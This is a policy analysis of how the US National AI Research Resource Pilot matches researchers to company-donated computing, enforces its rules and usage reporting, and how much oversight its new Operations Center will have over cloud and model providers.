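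The best reason to involve companies in these decisions is that they know their machines. The class of 150 students in Dahan and colleagues' example needs 3,000 GPU-hours, but Indiana's Jetstream2 charges 32 units for each hour, so the class must request 96,000 units. A teacher who asked for 3,000 units by mistake would get about 38 minutes of GPU time per student. Someone from the provider would spot this immediately, and a company's staff would spot similar mistakes in requests for its credits or tokens.

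Companies also know how much help their staff can give, which a reviewer at another university cannot judge. Applicants state on the proposal form whether support from a provider's staff is essential, helpful or unnecessary, and Microsoft offers to pair scientists who are new to machine learning with its own researchers.

The main objection is that a company has a conflict of interest. It might favour projects that promote its products, or turn away one that could embarrass it. In the ordinary track, peer review limits favouritism because a project has to pass review before it reaches the committee. Review is less effective against unfair rejection. A company could claim it lacked capacity, and outsiders would have trouble checking because the program publishes its awards but not its reasons for matching a project to one machine over another.

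The program could reduce the problem without losing the companies' technical advice. Proposals already have separate sections for the scientific goal, the computing estimate, the support needed and the team. Companies could judge technical fit mostly from the computing estimate and the support needed, and see the rest only if the program assigns them the project. NSF could also apply ACCESS's rule against reviewers with conflicts of interest to the matching committee.

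Uneven vetting is harder to fix because the program relies on so many separate providers. The same student might need government approval at Argonne, a matching university email address in Texas and only a principal investigator's assurance at a company. Anyone who wanted to avoid checks would choose the provider with the fewest, and the public cannot tell which one that is.

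## Which rules apply on a company's machines, and who can act on a breach?

A researcher with a login must follow four sets of rules: the conditions the NAIRR attaches to her allocation, the company's contract terms, her university's policies and the law. On its own machines, the company can enforce its contract immediately by cutting off her access, but no one can enforce the other rules that quickly. Companies write these contracts for their customers in general, though, and the terms have little to do with the NAIRR's priorities, such as open results and users who work for US organisations.

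| Rules | Who writes them | Whom they bind | Who could notice a breach | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program conditions | NSF and the pilot's staff | The PI and her team | The operating teams, mostly from the PI's own reports | Refuse another allocation; ask the provider to close the account |
| Provider terms | The company | The account holder, who answers for other users | The company and the account holder | Suspend or close the account, sometimes without warning |
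| University policies | The PI's university | Its staff and students | Colleagues, the IT and research offices | Discipline or dismiss the person |
| Export controls and sanctions | Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments | Researchers, universities and companies | Federal agencies, companies that screen users | Fine or prosecute |

### The NAIRR's own conditions

The program mostly relies on researchers to report on themselves. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's staff, the principal investigator sends two or three paragraphs after one month, a similar update after six months and a three-page report at the end. So a team could use a company's chips for a year and have to submit only about four pages in total, all written by the person responsible for any breach.

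The openness condition is also fairly loose. Columbia tells its researchers that all results must be publishable, but that teams need only release their products "to the extent possible". Products presumably include code and trained models, so a PI who wanted to keep a model private could probably find a reason not to release it.

In its first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot described these duties as expectations and named no penalty for ignoring them. The program could presumably reject the next application from a principal investigator who ignored them. To stop a project on a company's cloud partway through, it would have to ask whoever runs the account to close it.

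Deep Partnerships are a partial exception. UCF told applicants for Microsoft's credits in 2025 to be ready to publish their findings and share their project assets. Microsoft also worked directly with the teams, so it had a reason and an opportunity to check.

The 2024 call covered commercial work in a single sentence. PIs who believed their projects would produce intellectual property they could sell were to "work directly with" computing providers that could accommodate this. The NAIRR wanted open, "pre-competitive" results, meaning research that many companies could later build on, so the sentence reads most naturally as advice to leave the program and become an ordinary customer. It could also allow a side deal with a company already donating the computing, which would put the commercial part of a NAIRR project under a private contract.

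The rule depends on what the PI believes when she applies, so a project that turns into a product in its eighth month did not break it at the start. A university can also publish a method and patent it, so results can be both open and commercially valuable. Columbia's list keeps the openness rule but leaves out the advice about commercial projects.

### What a cloud company can do

Microsoft offers free credits to selected customers by email under a standard offer called Azure Sponsorship. It isn't clear whether NAIRR credits come under this offer, but its terms are a useful guide to how Microsoft treats customers who pay nothing. Customers may not mine cryptocurrency, attack other systems, send spam, break the law or do anything that could harm Microsoft or others. Microsoft can ask a customer to document how they use the service. If it believes "for any reason" that someone is using the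 account for a prohibited purpose, it can suspend or close the account at its sole discretion.

An older copy of Microsoft's general terms for online services gives customers more protection. In it, Microsoft agrees to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless the case is urgent. A researcher on free credits might therefore have weaker rights than a paying customer. However, a sponsored account is also subject to Microsoft's general agreement, so both sets of terms could apply to her.

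AWS can also suspend an account immediately upon notice, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. It can do this if the account poses a security risk, could harm other customers, exposes AWS to legal liability or may be fraudulent, or if anyone using it breaches the agreement. AWS also reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its acceptable use policy, and its service terms require customers to supply materials that AWS reasonably requests to verify that they are complying.

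AWS and Microsoft both make the customer responsible for everyone else on the account. Under the AWS customer agreement, a customer that learns one of its users has broken the rules must immediately suspend that user's access. Microsoft's customers must control who has access and make sure those users follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy. In a NAIRR project, these duties could fall to the PI, her university or CloudBank, depending on which is the customer.

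These clauses let the companies ask questions and collect documents, which is different from routinely reading customers' files. Cloud companies do automatically check for attacks and cryptocurrency mining, since both leave traces in network traffic and chip use.

Model companies see much more of the content, because every question and answer passes through their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish usage policies that restrict what people may do with their models, and use automated tools to look for misuse. These policies and checks could cause problems for a NAIRR project that tests whether a model gives dangerous answers, unless the company has agreed to the tests beforehand. Their commercial terms also restrict customers from using the models' answers to develop competing models, so a researcher who trained an open model on those answers could meet the NAIRR's openness condition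 but breach the company's terms.

### Does anyone have to tell NSF?

If AWS suspends a NAIRR account, its contract requires it to notify the customer. NSF is not the customer, and the clauses above do not entitle it to notice, though an unpublished agreement between NSF and a donor might.

Microsoft might resist a duty to report misuse. Its sponsorship offer includes a notice for educational institutions, which says Microsoft understands that giving the credits will not make it "subject to any reporting requirements". The notice is mainly about bribery and gifts to officials, so this phrase probably refers to rules on disclosing gifts, but Microsoft could still cite the phrase to argue against reporting misuse.

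Privacy law is another obstacle. Under the Stored Communications Act, a company that offers computing to the public generally may not voluntarily give a customer's records to a government agency. It may do so in some cases, such as in an emergency, to protect its own property or with the customer's consent. NSF could therefore solve much of the problem by requiring every research team, as a condition of its allocation, to consent to the provider reporting breaches to the program.

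A company can report a problem through the NAIRR Pilot help desk, which has a category for requests from resource providers, but the category doesn't oblige any company to report.

### How university systems differ

University centers run their machines on federal awards, so NSF can ask a center what went wrong and decline to fund its next system. Users of these machines must also accept a common acceptable use policy from ACCESS.

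Under the ACCESS policy, people may use an allocation only for the work described in their approved request, never for financial gain, and may not share accounts. Anyone who suspects misuse of an ACCESS login must immediately report it to the program's security team. The PI, the provider and the organisations that granted access can each suspend a user, and someone who breaks one center's rules can lose access to the others. ACCESS promises to report illegal activity to the authorities. Users also agree that ACCESS may share their logged information with cooperating organisations for security and accounting, which is the kind of consent NSF would need from users of a company's cloud.

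ACCESS also has leverage over all but its largest projects because it grants them up to half of the available credits at first and the rest after a progress report. It blocks every new request from a project, including extensions, if any member's email address doesn't match their employer, so the PI has a strong reason to keep the user list accurate. Nothing in Columbia's account of the NAIRR suggests that a project gets more computing by submitting its one-month update.

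ACCESS wrote its clause on approved purposes and its vetting duties for PIs for its own allocations. The clause refers to an "approved ACCESS project", which a NAIRR project is not, though the centers' own policies probably close this gap.

CloudBank brings some of the university model to commercial clouds. According to the AWS Public Sector Blog, CloudBank manages its funds centrally and its projects come under an NSF cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the agency stays involved in the work. The blog describes CloudBank's work for NSF grants, and NAIRR credits may come on different terms. But if CloudBank is Amazon's customer for a NAIRR project, Amazon sends any notice of suspension to an organisation that NSF funds and can question.

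### Export controls, sanctions and the identity of customers

US sanctions, which the Treasury Department enforces, prohibit companies from providing most services to people in countries such as Iran. The Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know it was breaking the rules, so cloud companies have a strong reason to block users from these countries, whatever the NAIRR requires.

Export controls are less help. The Commerce Department has long held that renting someone time on a computer is not, in itself, an export of the computer. The controls can still apply to restricted software that someone sends through the account, or to an American who knowingly helps with certain foreign weapons or military work. They generally do not cover the findings of research that scientists intend to publish, so the NAIRR's openness condition probably puts many projects outside the controls.

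In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who really own or control an account. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who rented enough computing to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the reporting duty, in January 2025. The identification duty comes from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not end that part of the proposal.

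Even a final rule would do little for the NAIRR. The account holder is usually an American researcher, university or service, so a cloud company would correctly record a US customer. The rule would be most useful against a foreign company that opened an account in its own name or through a front. It would not help detect a US student who gave her password to someone abroad.

### A login shared abroad

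Suppose the biologist from the last section, who is training a model on medical scans, has a doctoral student who gives his cloud password to a former classmate in Paris. The classmate, who isn't on the project's list of users, fixes some code. He doesn't work through an eligible US organisation, so the project has broken a NAIRR condition. The student has probably broken Microsoft's terms too, since customers may not lend its products to third parties unless their agreement allows it.

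The company might see a login from a French address, but this would be weak evidence of a breach, since the student could be at a conference. A foreign address also doesn't by itself break the terms of Microsoft's sponsorship offer, which is open to customers in France and even in China. If the project uses CloudBank, ACCESS handles the login and might notice the same person signing in from Ohio and Paris within an hour.

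The biologist is most likely to find out, because she sees the code. She can remove the student or make him change his password. If the account is on AWS and she is the customer, she has to suspend his access immediately. The cloud contract doesn't require her or Amazon to tell NSF. If the password was for an ACCESS login, she would have to tell ACCESS's security team.

The case would be much more serious if the classmate were in Tehran, because the company would then have provided a service to someone in a sanctioned country. It would probably close the account quickly, and it might report itself to the Treasury, which reduces penalties for companies that do so.

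An ACCESS allocation could have made the classmate's help legitimate, because ACCESS allows collaborators abroad if they meet its eligibility rules and the center agrees. The same person could therefore legitimately use a San Diego supercomputer through ACCESS but break the rules by using it through the NAIRR.

### An allocation that trains a commercial product

Now suppose the biologist has started a company. She uses her NAIRR credits to train a better version of the model, sells it to hospitals and publishes a paper on a weaker version.

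The cloud provider has the best view of the computing but the least reason to object to commercial training. Training a model to sell uses the same chips in the same way as training one to publish, and many cloud customers pay for computing to do just that. Commercial training isn't among the uses that Microsoft's sponsorship offer prohibits. However, Microsoft states that it intends the credits to benefit the customer's organisation, not its individual employees. If the biologist's own company sold the product, that might go against this intention, but if her university licensed it, that would not.

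The program would have to learn about the product from her reports, and she could accurately report that she trained a model and published a paper without mentioning the product. Someone at the university is more likely to notice, perhaps the office that handles patents or a colleague who sees the company's website. The university can enforce its own rules on inventions and conflicts of interest, which often matter more to a professor than losing an allocation.

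The university could act without telling NSF unless a federal rule or grant required it to report. If the program found out, it could ask the provider to close the account, but she might already have spent the credits. Lying in her reports would be riskier than staying silent, because knowingly making a false statement in a matter before a federal agency can be a crime.

The breach would be much clearer on an ACCESS allocation, because ACCESS bans use for financial gain outright and does not support proprietary work. The center's staff could suspend her for departing from her approved request.

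### A stolen account

In the third case, a thief steals the student's credentials and uses the project's chips to mine cryptocurrency. This time the company has strong reasons to act, because mining wastes machines it could rent to others, breaks its terms and may come with attacks on other customers. It might notice within hours, since a project that normally uses four chips on weekdays would suddenly use as many as it could get, day and night.

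Microsoft or AWS could suspend the account immediately. The biologist, her university or CloudBank could also cut off the stolen login, and ACCESS could do so if it was an ACCESS ID. The cost of a delay depends on the type of credit. Microsoft disables a sponsored subscription when it reaches its usage cap, which limits most of the loss to the credits, although the free offer does not cover products from other sellers. On AWS, a promotional credit reduces the bill but does not cap it, so a thief could keep running up charges after the credit ran out.

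Reporting a stolen login matters most when one password opens several systems. In May 2020, supercomputing centers in several European countries took machines offline after attackers got in with stolen logins. Researchers often have accounts at more than one center, so a theft at one is a warning to the others. This seems to be why ACCESS users have to report a stolen login immediately. A company that created the NAIRR account itself would notify its customer, but the cloud terms would not require it to warn NSF or the Texas and San Diego centers, where the same student might have used the same password.

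### The record of enforcement

ACCESS provides the clearest recent evidence that anyone is closing accounts. In its answers to users' questions about the 2025 eligibility rules, ACCESS confirms that it is terminating accounts with restricted international associations, but it doesn't say how many. It treated researchers with no institution more leniently, leaving existing allocations in place but refusing to process new requests.

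The best-known case of misuse predates the NAIRR. In 2014, NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used NSF-supported supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, using more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher lost access to NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended the person from receiving awards from any federal agency.

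That penalty followed from the researcher's federal ties. The universities had NSF-supported machines to protect, and the inspector general could examine how people used them. If the researcher had mined on donated Azure credits, Microsoft would have had clear grounds to close the account. The inspector general might still have had authority to investigate, since the NAIRR is an NSF program, but Microsoft's sponsorship terms would not have required it to report the case.

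Programs also take computing away from people who don't use it. The Department of Energy publishes its rules for this in advance. Its Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* covers ALCC, a program that allocates time on the Department's supercomputers. On 1 November 2026, a project that has used less than 10% of its hours will lose a quarter of the unused balance, and one that has used between 10% and 25% will lose 15%. A project with one million hours that has used 50,000 would lose 237,500. ACCESS has no such fixed schedule, but projects forfeit whatever is left when their allocation ends, and a provider can cut a large balance when a project asks for more time.

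On company machines, access usually ends automatically under the terms of the gift, as it did when Microsoft's partnership credits reached their end date. AWS research credits expire one year after AWS adds them to an account, but it isn't clear that this general program's rules applied to NAIRR awards. Under its sponsorship offer, Microsoft may also give notice and then remove the machines of a customer who has been inactive for more than 90 days.

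Who gets unused computing depends on who owns the machine. Hours that a team forfeits on a university system leave more capacity for other researchers, whereas a company spends nothing on cloud credits that expire. Unless the company reissues those credits to another NAIRR project, it has given less than it promised.

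## What do companies record about use, and what reaches the government?

A central database receives a record of nearly every job run on the university machines that NSF funds, normally within a day and with the user's name attached. NSF staff can consult it. Companies meter use just as closely because they charge for it, but it is much less clear what they pass on. They probably send something, since one of the pilot's operating teams coordinates "resource usage reporting", according to the NAIRR Pilot governance page. The pilot's public guidance does not seem to list which fields companies report, in what units or on what schedule.

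| Where the project runs | What the provider normally records | Unit | What reaches NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| University supercomputer | User, project, servers used, start and end times, charge | Server-hours or credits | Job records and daily logs |
| Commercial cloud through CloudBank | Type of machine, hours, price, storage and other services | Dollars | Some usage data, in an unclear form |
| Commercial cloud on a company's own credits | The same | Dollars | Unknown |
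| Donated cluster | Chips reserved, and for how long | GPU-hours | Unknown |
| Model service | Model used, tokens in and out, price | Tokens | Unknown |

The entries for companies describe how such services usually bill customers. No contributor seems to have published the records it keeps on NAIRR projects.

### The trail from a university machine

Suppose the biologist trains her model on a university supercomputer through ACCESS. ACCESS's *AMIE Documentation* describes the Allocations Management Information Exchange, the message system that tells the center about her new allocation and lets the two sides exchange account details. Once she starts running jobs, the center reports her usage to ACCESS through a separate interface.

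XSEDE's *Usage API*, written for the program that ACCESS replaced in 2022, specifies what these reports contain. For each job, the center must report the username, the project, the machine, the number of nodes (servers, each of which may hold several GPUs), the job's submission, start and end times, and the charge to the allocation. The center can also include the queue, the number of processor cores, the memory and a name for the job.

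The record has no field for GPUs, so an analyst has to calculate GPU-hours by multiplying the nodes, the hours and the number of GPUs per node. This works only if the job had the whole server to itself. If the biologist used one GPU in a four-GPU server while other people used the rest, the record could still show one node, and the estimate would be four times too high.

The charge is also an imperfect guide to use, because centers can send adjustments, including refunds. If a center refunds a job that crashed halfway, the project's total charge goes down even though the chips ran.

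The interface returns any record that fails its checks so that the center can correct it. Storage and adjustment records, for example, must match a project and a username already registered with the program. These checks catch clerical errors but can't detect jobs that the center never reported.

A team at the University at Buffalo also collects the centers' raw logs for ACCESS. *ACCESS Metrics* (Weeden, 2024) lists what the team receives directly from the centers, including accounting logs from the schedulers that assign jobs to nodes, performance data from individual nodes, network logs, and logs from research clouds. It names the NAIRR pilot and CloudBank among the programs whose usage the team collects, so the logs of NAIRR projects on university systems very likely follow the same route as the biologist's.

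The data go into XDMoD, a database with a web portal. It takes in new information every day, according to *The Data Analytics Framework for XDMoD*. What people can see depends on their role. University at Buffalo's *ACCESS Metrics* lists users, principal investigators, provider staff and NSF program managers as recipients of reports.

NSF also wants data from machines that it funds but ACCESS does not allocate, such as campus clusters. Under a draft ACCESS procedure dated September 2023, these centers would send a daily copy of the scheduler's log, a list matching usernames to full names, and a file with the number of nodes, cores and GPUs on the machine. That file keeps a history of changes, so an analyst can look up how many GPUs a system had in any month. Under the draft, NSF staff would have access to the data.

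ACCESS's *For Resource Providers* describes usage tracking as "required for NSF supported infrastructure". That rule does not seem to cover a chip in Microsoft's data center that NSF did not pay for.

### Gaps in the public records

Even the university records have gaps, some of which affect AI work in particular. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) analysed ten years of data from ACCESS and XSEDE. Nearly every system reported its jobs, but some had not sent performance data, which show what software a job ran and how it used the hardware. For Python programs on GPUs, which include most AI research, the performance data came from only one machine, Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh.

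Shared accounts can also hide who ran a job. A science gateway is a website that lets researchers run a particular kind of calculation without logging in to the supercomputer, and all of its jobs run under one account. Between September 2022 and December 2023, 25 gateways ran jobs for 35,185 reported users, about three times the number of people who submitted jobs without a gateway. Thirteen of the 25 gateways provided no information about their users, so the true number was higher. Because a gateway's jobs share an account, ACCESS's *Science Gateway Usage Reporting* tells gateways to send usernames separately. If a research group used one account for everybody on a company's system, the company's records would likewise show the account and not the person.

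Newer ways of running software also took time to appear in the data. Part of the San Diego center's Expanse system runs on Kubernetes, a tool many companies use to manage packaged programs for AI work. White and colleagues noted that this part had reported only test jobs by March 2024.

### What a company has on file

A detailed cloud bill usually lists every type of machine a customer rented, the hours, the price and the account, with separate lines for storage and data transfer. This is better than the ACCESS record in one respect, because the machine type determines the number and kind of chips. But companies can also produce a summary with one dollar figure per service, and NSF couldn't tell from a monthly total for "virtual machines" whether the customer had rented H100s or ordinary processors.

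CloudBank probably gives NSF its clearest view of commercial clouds. Weeden's list of programs shows that the Buffalo team collects at least some CloudBank data, but it isn't clear how much detail the team gets, because the sources he listed for XDMoD are typical of university systems and do not include commercial bills. Weeden also didn't say whether the NAIRR data cover company machines.

A donated cluster needs the least record-keeping. If NVIDIA reserves 256 GPUs for one project, it only has to record the first and last day. The total GPU time reserved is the same whether the team trains a model continuously or leaves the chips idle while it fixes its data. The team may run its own scheduler on the cluster and keep a log as good as any university's, but NVIDIA may have no reason to collect it.

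Model companies count the tokens a user sends and the tokens the model returns. In Michael and Middelkoop's sample request, a public data service with about a million monthly users expected to send 50 million tokens a month to an OpenAI model and get 75 million back. The request lists the cost as $1,335 a month, but the prices it quotes give $1,375. The presenters had labelled this request "Excellent". Readers can catch this small mistake only because the request gives the token counts as well as the dollars.

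Some contributors also store technical measurements. The Mass Open Cloud's data on how its machines are running could show whether chips were busy, unlike a bill or a reservation. Weights & Biases software logs a training run's settings, its progress and how heavily it uses the chips. This log probably comes closer than any other record to describing what a team trained, but each team decides whether to use the software and what to log.

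Where NSF has no usage data, it can still look at the size of the award, because the program knows how much it allocated to every project, including those on company machines. The program also publishes information about each allocation next to the principal investigator's name. An award of credits caps use only if the account stops when the credits run out and the team adds no money of its own. Microsoft's sponsored subscriptions stop when the credits run out, but AWS accounts do not.

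### Which records can be added together

ACCESS already combines and compares use of very different machines by converting it to a common unit, the ACCESS Credit Equivalent, defined as one hour on one processor core of Expanse. Each center sets an exchange rate between this unit and its own. For 2023, White and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion of these units used on batch systems, where jobs wait in a queue, and about 120 million on research clouds.

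The unit works more like a currency than a measure of computing, because centers decide what an hour on their machines is worth. ACCESS also lets them vary the rate to manage demand, so an hour on a popular GPU might use more credits one year than the next even if the GPU is no faster. White and colleagues avoided this variation by using each center's fixed base rate. Their totals are a fair guide to how much of the national supply a field or a university used, but converting them to FLOP would require the original logs.

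GPU-hours are closer to a physical measure, but only hours on the same chip add up directly. In another sample request from Michael and Middelkoop, a research team needed about 500 hours on an A100 to train its model once. The team wanted to do 200 runs, split between A100s at Purdue and Intel chips in San Diego, so it asked for 50,000 hours on the A100s and 25,000 on the Intel chips. These figures imply that, for this model, an hour on the Intel chip did as much work as two on the A100.

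The same team found that H100s trained its model about twice as fast as A100s. The H100's rated speed is more than three times as high, at about 10^15 operations a second against 3.1 × 10^14 at the precision commonly used for training. The actual speedup therefore depends on the model as well as the chip. When NSF staff converted the pilot's GPU time into A100 hours, any single rate would have been wrong for some projects.

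Spending in dollars is easy to total across clouds, but a dollar buys different amounts of computing depending on the date, the contract and the machine. Tokens can't be converted into GPU-hours unless the company discloses how much computing each token takes, which companies that sell access to their models generally keep secret.

### What $3.5 million of credits could train

The largest award that Microsoft offered through the NAIRR, up to $3.5 million in credits, shows how much the choice of record matters. Suppose NSF knew only the dollar amount and wanted to know how large a model the project could train. The calculation would be

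FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour) × 3,600 × chip speed × share of peak speed achieved.

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The calculation uses a share of peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 35% is plausible for a large training run. Microsoft does not seem to have published what it charged NAIRR teams per GPU-hour, so this estimate assumes a low price of $3 and a high price of $12.

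At $3 an hour, the credits buy about 1.17 million GPU-hours, or 4.2 billion seconds of chip time. H100s each running at 35% of 10^15 operations a second would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

| What the credits buy | Assumed price | Share of peak | GPU-hours | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, low price | $3 an hour | 35% | 1.17 million | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| H100s, lower efficiency | $3 an hour | 22% | 1.17 million | 9 × 10^23 |
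| H100s, high price | $12 an hour | 35% | 292,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| A100s | $3 an hour | 35% | 1.17 million | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Calls to a model service | $5 and $15 per million tokens | Not applicable | None | None |

The 22% row comes from the sample team's experience. If its A100s ran at 35% of their peak and H100s were only twice as fast, the H100s would have run at about 22% of theirs.

OpenAI reported that training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Every row with GPUs comes to at least that much. The low-price case is nearly five times that amount, and would need about 190 H100s running continuously from 1 October to 15 June, the period Microsoft set for its projects. These figures are upper limits, because a real project would spend part of its credits on storage, testing and other services.

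Price alone changes the estimate by a factor of four. This uncertainty is the easiest to remove, because nobody would need the price if the company reported GPU-hours by chip type. The share of peak performance would still be a guess unless the provider measured it, but that guess would probably change the result by a factor of two or so.

The model-service row is zero because the researcher's questions don't change the model. At the sample request's prices and mix of text, $3.5 million would buy about 320 billion tokens. Producing them would take a great deal of computing on the company's chips, but none of it would be training. However, some services, such as SambaNova's, let customers fine-tune a model, and a provider would have to report fine-tuning separately. A researcher could also train another model on the answers, in which case one company would have the token count and a different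 provider would have the GPU-hours.

### What nobody records

The standard records don't show what a project trained. Training a language model and simulating a protein can take the same number of hours on the same machine and produce identical lines on a bill. The ACCESS usage record has an optional job name, but the user chooses it and it may not describe the work.

The Buffalo team had this problem even with node-level data from a national supercomputer, which is much more detailed than a bill. White and colleagues saw that Python jobs on GPUs were growing quickly in number and size, while use of two well-known molecular simulation programs barely grew. They inferred the presence of AI from the programming language and concluded that it was "likely" the reason for the growth.

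Project totals also don't show the size of individual runs. The request from the team planning 200 runs equals about 100,000 A100-hours, or 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP at 35% of peak, but each run would use only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A scheduler log would list each job's start and end times, while a monthly bill would show the same total whether the team trained 200 small models or one large one.

According to Michael and Middelkoop, a principal investigator may hold several NAIRR projects at once. An investigator with several projects could train one model in stages on different providers' machines. Each provider would have an accurate record of its own part. To see the whole run, someone would have to collect the records, convert them to a common unit and know that they belonged to the same model.

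Only the researcher describes the model, in her proposal, her progress reports and the title and abstract on the public list of awards. These descriptions are useful mainly for checking the provider's numbers. If the biologist's abstract described fine-tuning a small model on medical scans and the cloud bill showed a million H100-hours, the mismatch would be obvious to anyone who had both documents, but NSF has the abstract and the company has the bill.

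## What authority will the new Operations Center have over companies?

NSF has told the new NAIRR Operations Center to set security requirements for the program's partners, but has published nothing that lets the center audit a company, demand its records or remove it from the program. Center staff could compare a project's abstract with its cloud bill only if the company agreed to share the bill. The center's influence will come mostly from running the website where researchers apply for computing, and possibly from running the allocation process.

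### The award and its limits

NSF announced the center on 1 September 2026. According to Bruch, award 2616251 gives the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein directs both the San Diego center and the new one, and NSF requires the new center's director to spend more than half his time on it.

The award comes to $7 million a year. If each employee costs about $200,000 with overheads, that pays for about 35 people, who must build the website, support users, reach new institutions and collect statistics. Even if the center had the legal power to audit the program's 28 partners, it would have few people to do it.

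In its 2025 notice (NSF 25-546), NSF also rules out two jobs that would have given the center power over providers. NSF will not pay the center to buy or run the machines that researchers use, though the center may run supporting equipment. NSF also will not pay it to hold competitions that choose and fund resources. Companies will therefore keep operating their own systems, and the Program Management Office (PMO) at NSF will presumably keep recruiting them.

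ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* reported that the center would "oversee" resource providers. NSF used the weaker word "coordinate", which fits the 2025 notice better.

### What the security requirements could cover

The center's duty to set "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" is the closest it comes to having authority over companies. Under NSF's definitions, Microsoft is a partner and its Azure cloud is a resource, so the requirements could apply to both.

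The duty takes up part of one sentence in a long document. NSF did not define "appropriate," set a deadline for writing the requirements, or name a penalty for a partner that ignores them. It wanted the center's leaders to have experience in cybersecurity and research security, but it did not ask applicants for a separate section on security or list security among the additional criteria for judging proposals.

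The center could extend ACCESS's rules to every NAIRR provider, so that a student on a company's cloud would need a verified employer and their own login. It could also require providers to report stolen logins. Large cloud companies already pay outside auditors to certify their general security, so they would probably accept rules on passwords or encryption without much argument. They would be more likely to resist having to tell the program about every suspended account.

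The center's authority comes from a cooperative agreement between NSF and the University of California, San Diego. Microsoft and NVIDIA are not parties to that agreement. A security requirement would bind them only if they accepted it, perhaps in an agreement with NSF or as a condition of staying in the program.

| Action | What the 2025 notice provides | What the center would still need |
|---|---|---|
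| Audit a company's systems or accounts | Regular contact with the company's technical staff | The company's written consent |
| Obtain usage records | A duty to propose and track statistics, which may cover providers' activity | A promise by the company to report |
| Exclude a company | No stated power | A decision by NSF |
| Turn away a user | Security requirements for users and access controls on the website | Control of allocations, or help from whoever runs them |

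NSF planned to add conditions on both sides' responsibilities to the final award, but it does not seem to have published them. These conditions could give the center more specific duties towards companies, but they could not by themselves bind a company that has not signed anything.

### The partner forum

The center is supposed to meet companies through the NAIRR partner forum, which companies organise themselves. They use it to share good practice with each other and to give feedback to the PMO and the center. NSF attends, and the center must too. The center must also keep in touch with the engineers who handle each company's contribution.

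NSF gave the center no role in choosing the members of the companies' forum or setting its agenda. The center has much more control over the User Forum, the equivalent body for researchers. It will convene that forum and write its first rules, although users will then elect their own chair and board.

NSF probably chose the word "individual" deliberately to describe the companies' feedback. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a group that an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice may have to hold open meetings and publish its papers. NSF can avoid these requirements if the companies run the forum and each speaks for itself. But the public may then never learn what they discuss, and the forum is a poor place to agree on common rules.

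It is still useful because a company's engineers will know whether their billing system can separate NAIRR projects from other customers, and the center could learn this in one meeting instead of writing a reporting rule that companies can't follow. Companies may also copy each other. If one showed that it could send monthly GPU-hours at little cost, the others would find it harder to argue that this was impractical.

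### Statistics and incentives

The center must develop measures of the program's success. NSF suggested measuring user and provider activity, the number of students and researchers who benefit, and the program's reach across the country. This gives the center a good reason to ask every company for figures, but a count of active projects would satisfy NSF's suggestion without anyone reporting GPU-hours.

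NSF suggested measuring longer-term results by counting the discoveries, patents, jobs and startups that grow out of NAIRR research. None of its suggested measures covers breaches, late reports or providers that fail a security check. The biologist who started a company with a model she trained on NAIRR credits could therefore be counted as a success even if nobody had checked whether she met the openness condition.

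One of the program's four goals is to increase the capacity and use of public and private resources. The center's measures must follow these goals, and NSF will consider its performance when deciding on further funding. A center that drove away a major donor by insisting on detailed records would look worse on capacity and use. The center could cite another goal, advancing AI "interpretability, security, and trust", to support stricter rules, but NSF has not explained how it would weigh the two goals against each other.

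NSF may also fund a separate evaluator or set up an advisory board to examine the whole program, and the center would have to cooperate with either one. An outside evaluator that did not need to please donors could better judge how companies handle their duties, but it would still depend on records the companies chose to share.

### If a company refuses to report

If a company pledged GPU-hours and then stopped telling the program how many of those hours researchers have used, the center could first ask the company's technical staff, since the cause may be a broken script or an employee who left. If the company refused, the center could take the matter to the PMO.

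NSF could then threaten to stop sending projects to the company, which might work if the company values its place in a national program. But leaving would save the company money, and the researchers on its machines would lose their computing mid-project, so NSF would probably accept a rough total instead.

The center has more leverage over a company when it controls something that the company or its users need. NSF wants it to build a portal, a single website where researchers find and request resources. The portal will have its own access controls, so the center could refuse, without the company's permission, to process requests from researchers who had not proved where they work.

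The portal could also produce its own records. Bruch reports that it will build on Tapis, software from the Texas center that lets people run jobs on remote computers through a website. If researchers started their cloud jobs through the portal, the center would have a log of what they launched and when, independent of the company's bill. The log would miss anyone who signed in to the cloud directly, as a researcher training a large model would probably prefer to do. A company would also have to connect its service to the portal, and nothing published requires that.

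The San Diego center can also get records through CloudBank, which it leads. A customer is entitled to see its own bill, so if CloudBank holds the account for a project on Amazon's cloud, its staff can see what the project spent. The center therefore has better access to some companies' records as their customer than as the operator of the NAIRR.

This also creates a conflict of interest. The San Diego and Texas centers both run machines that NAIRR researchers use, so the Operations Center will set security requirements for its own parent institutions. Its staff could be tempted to recommend CloudBank to researchers over a company's donated credits. They know these systems well, which is presumably part of why they won the award, but NSF would need to check that they hold their own machines to the same rules.

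### When the center takes over

The center will take on its work in stages, following NSF milestones that count from the start of the award. Neither NSF nor the San Diego center seems to have announced the start date, so the dates in this table assume 1 September 2026.

| Months after the start | What the center must do | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Send NSF a project execution plan, including plans for operations, the portal and contact with partners | December 2026 |
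| 6 | Send an updated plan for collecting statistics and outcomes | March 2027 |
| 12 | Replace the pilot's website | September 2027 |
| 12 | Send a plan for handling allocations and user support | September 2027 |
| 24 | Finish taking over the pilot's operations, where applicable | September 2028 |
| 24 | Undergo an NSF review of its performance | September 2028 |

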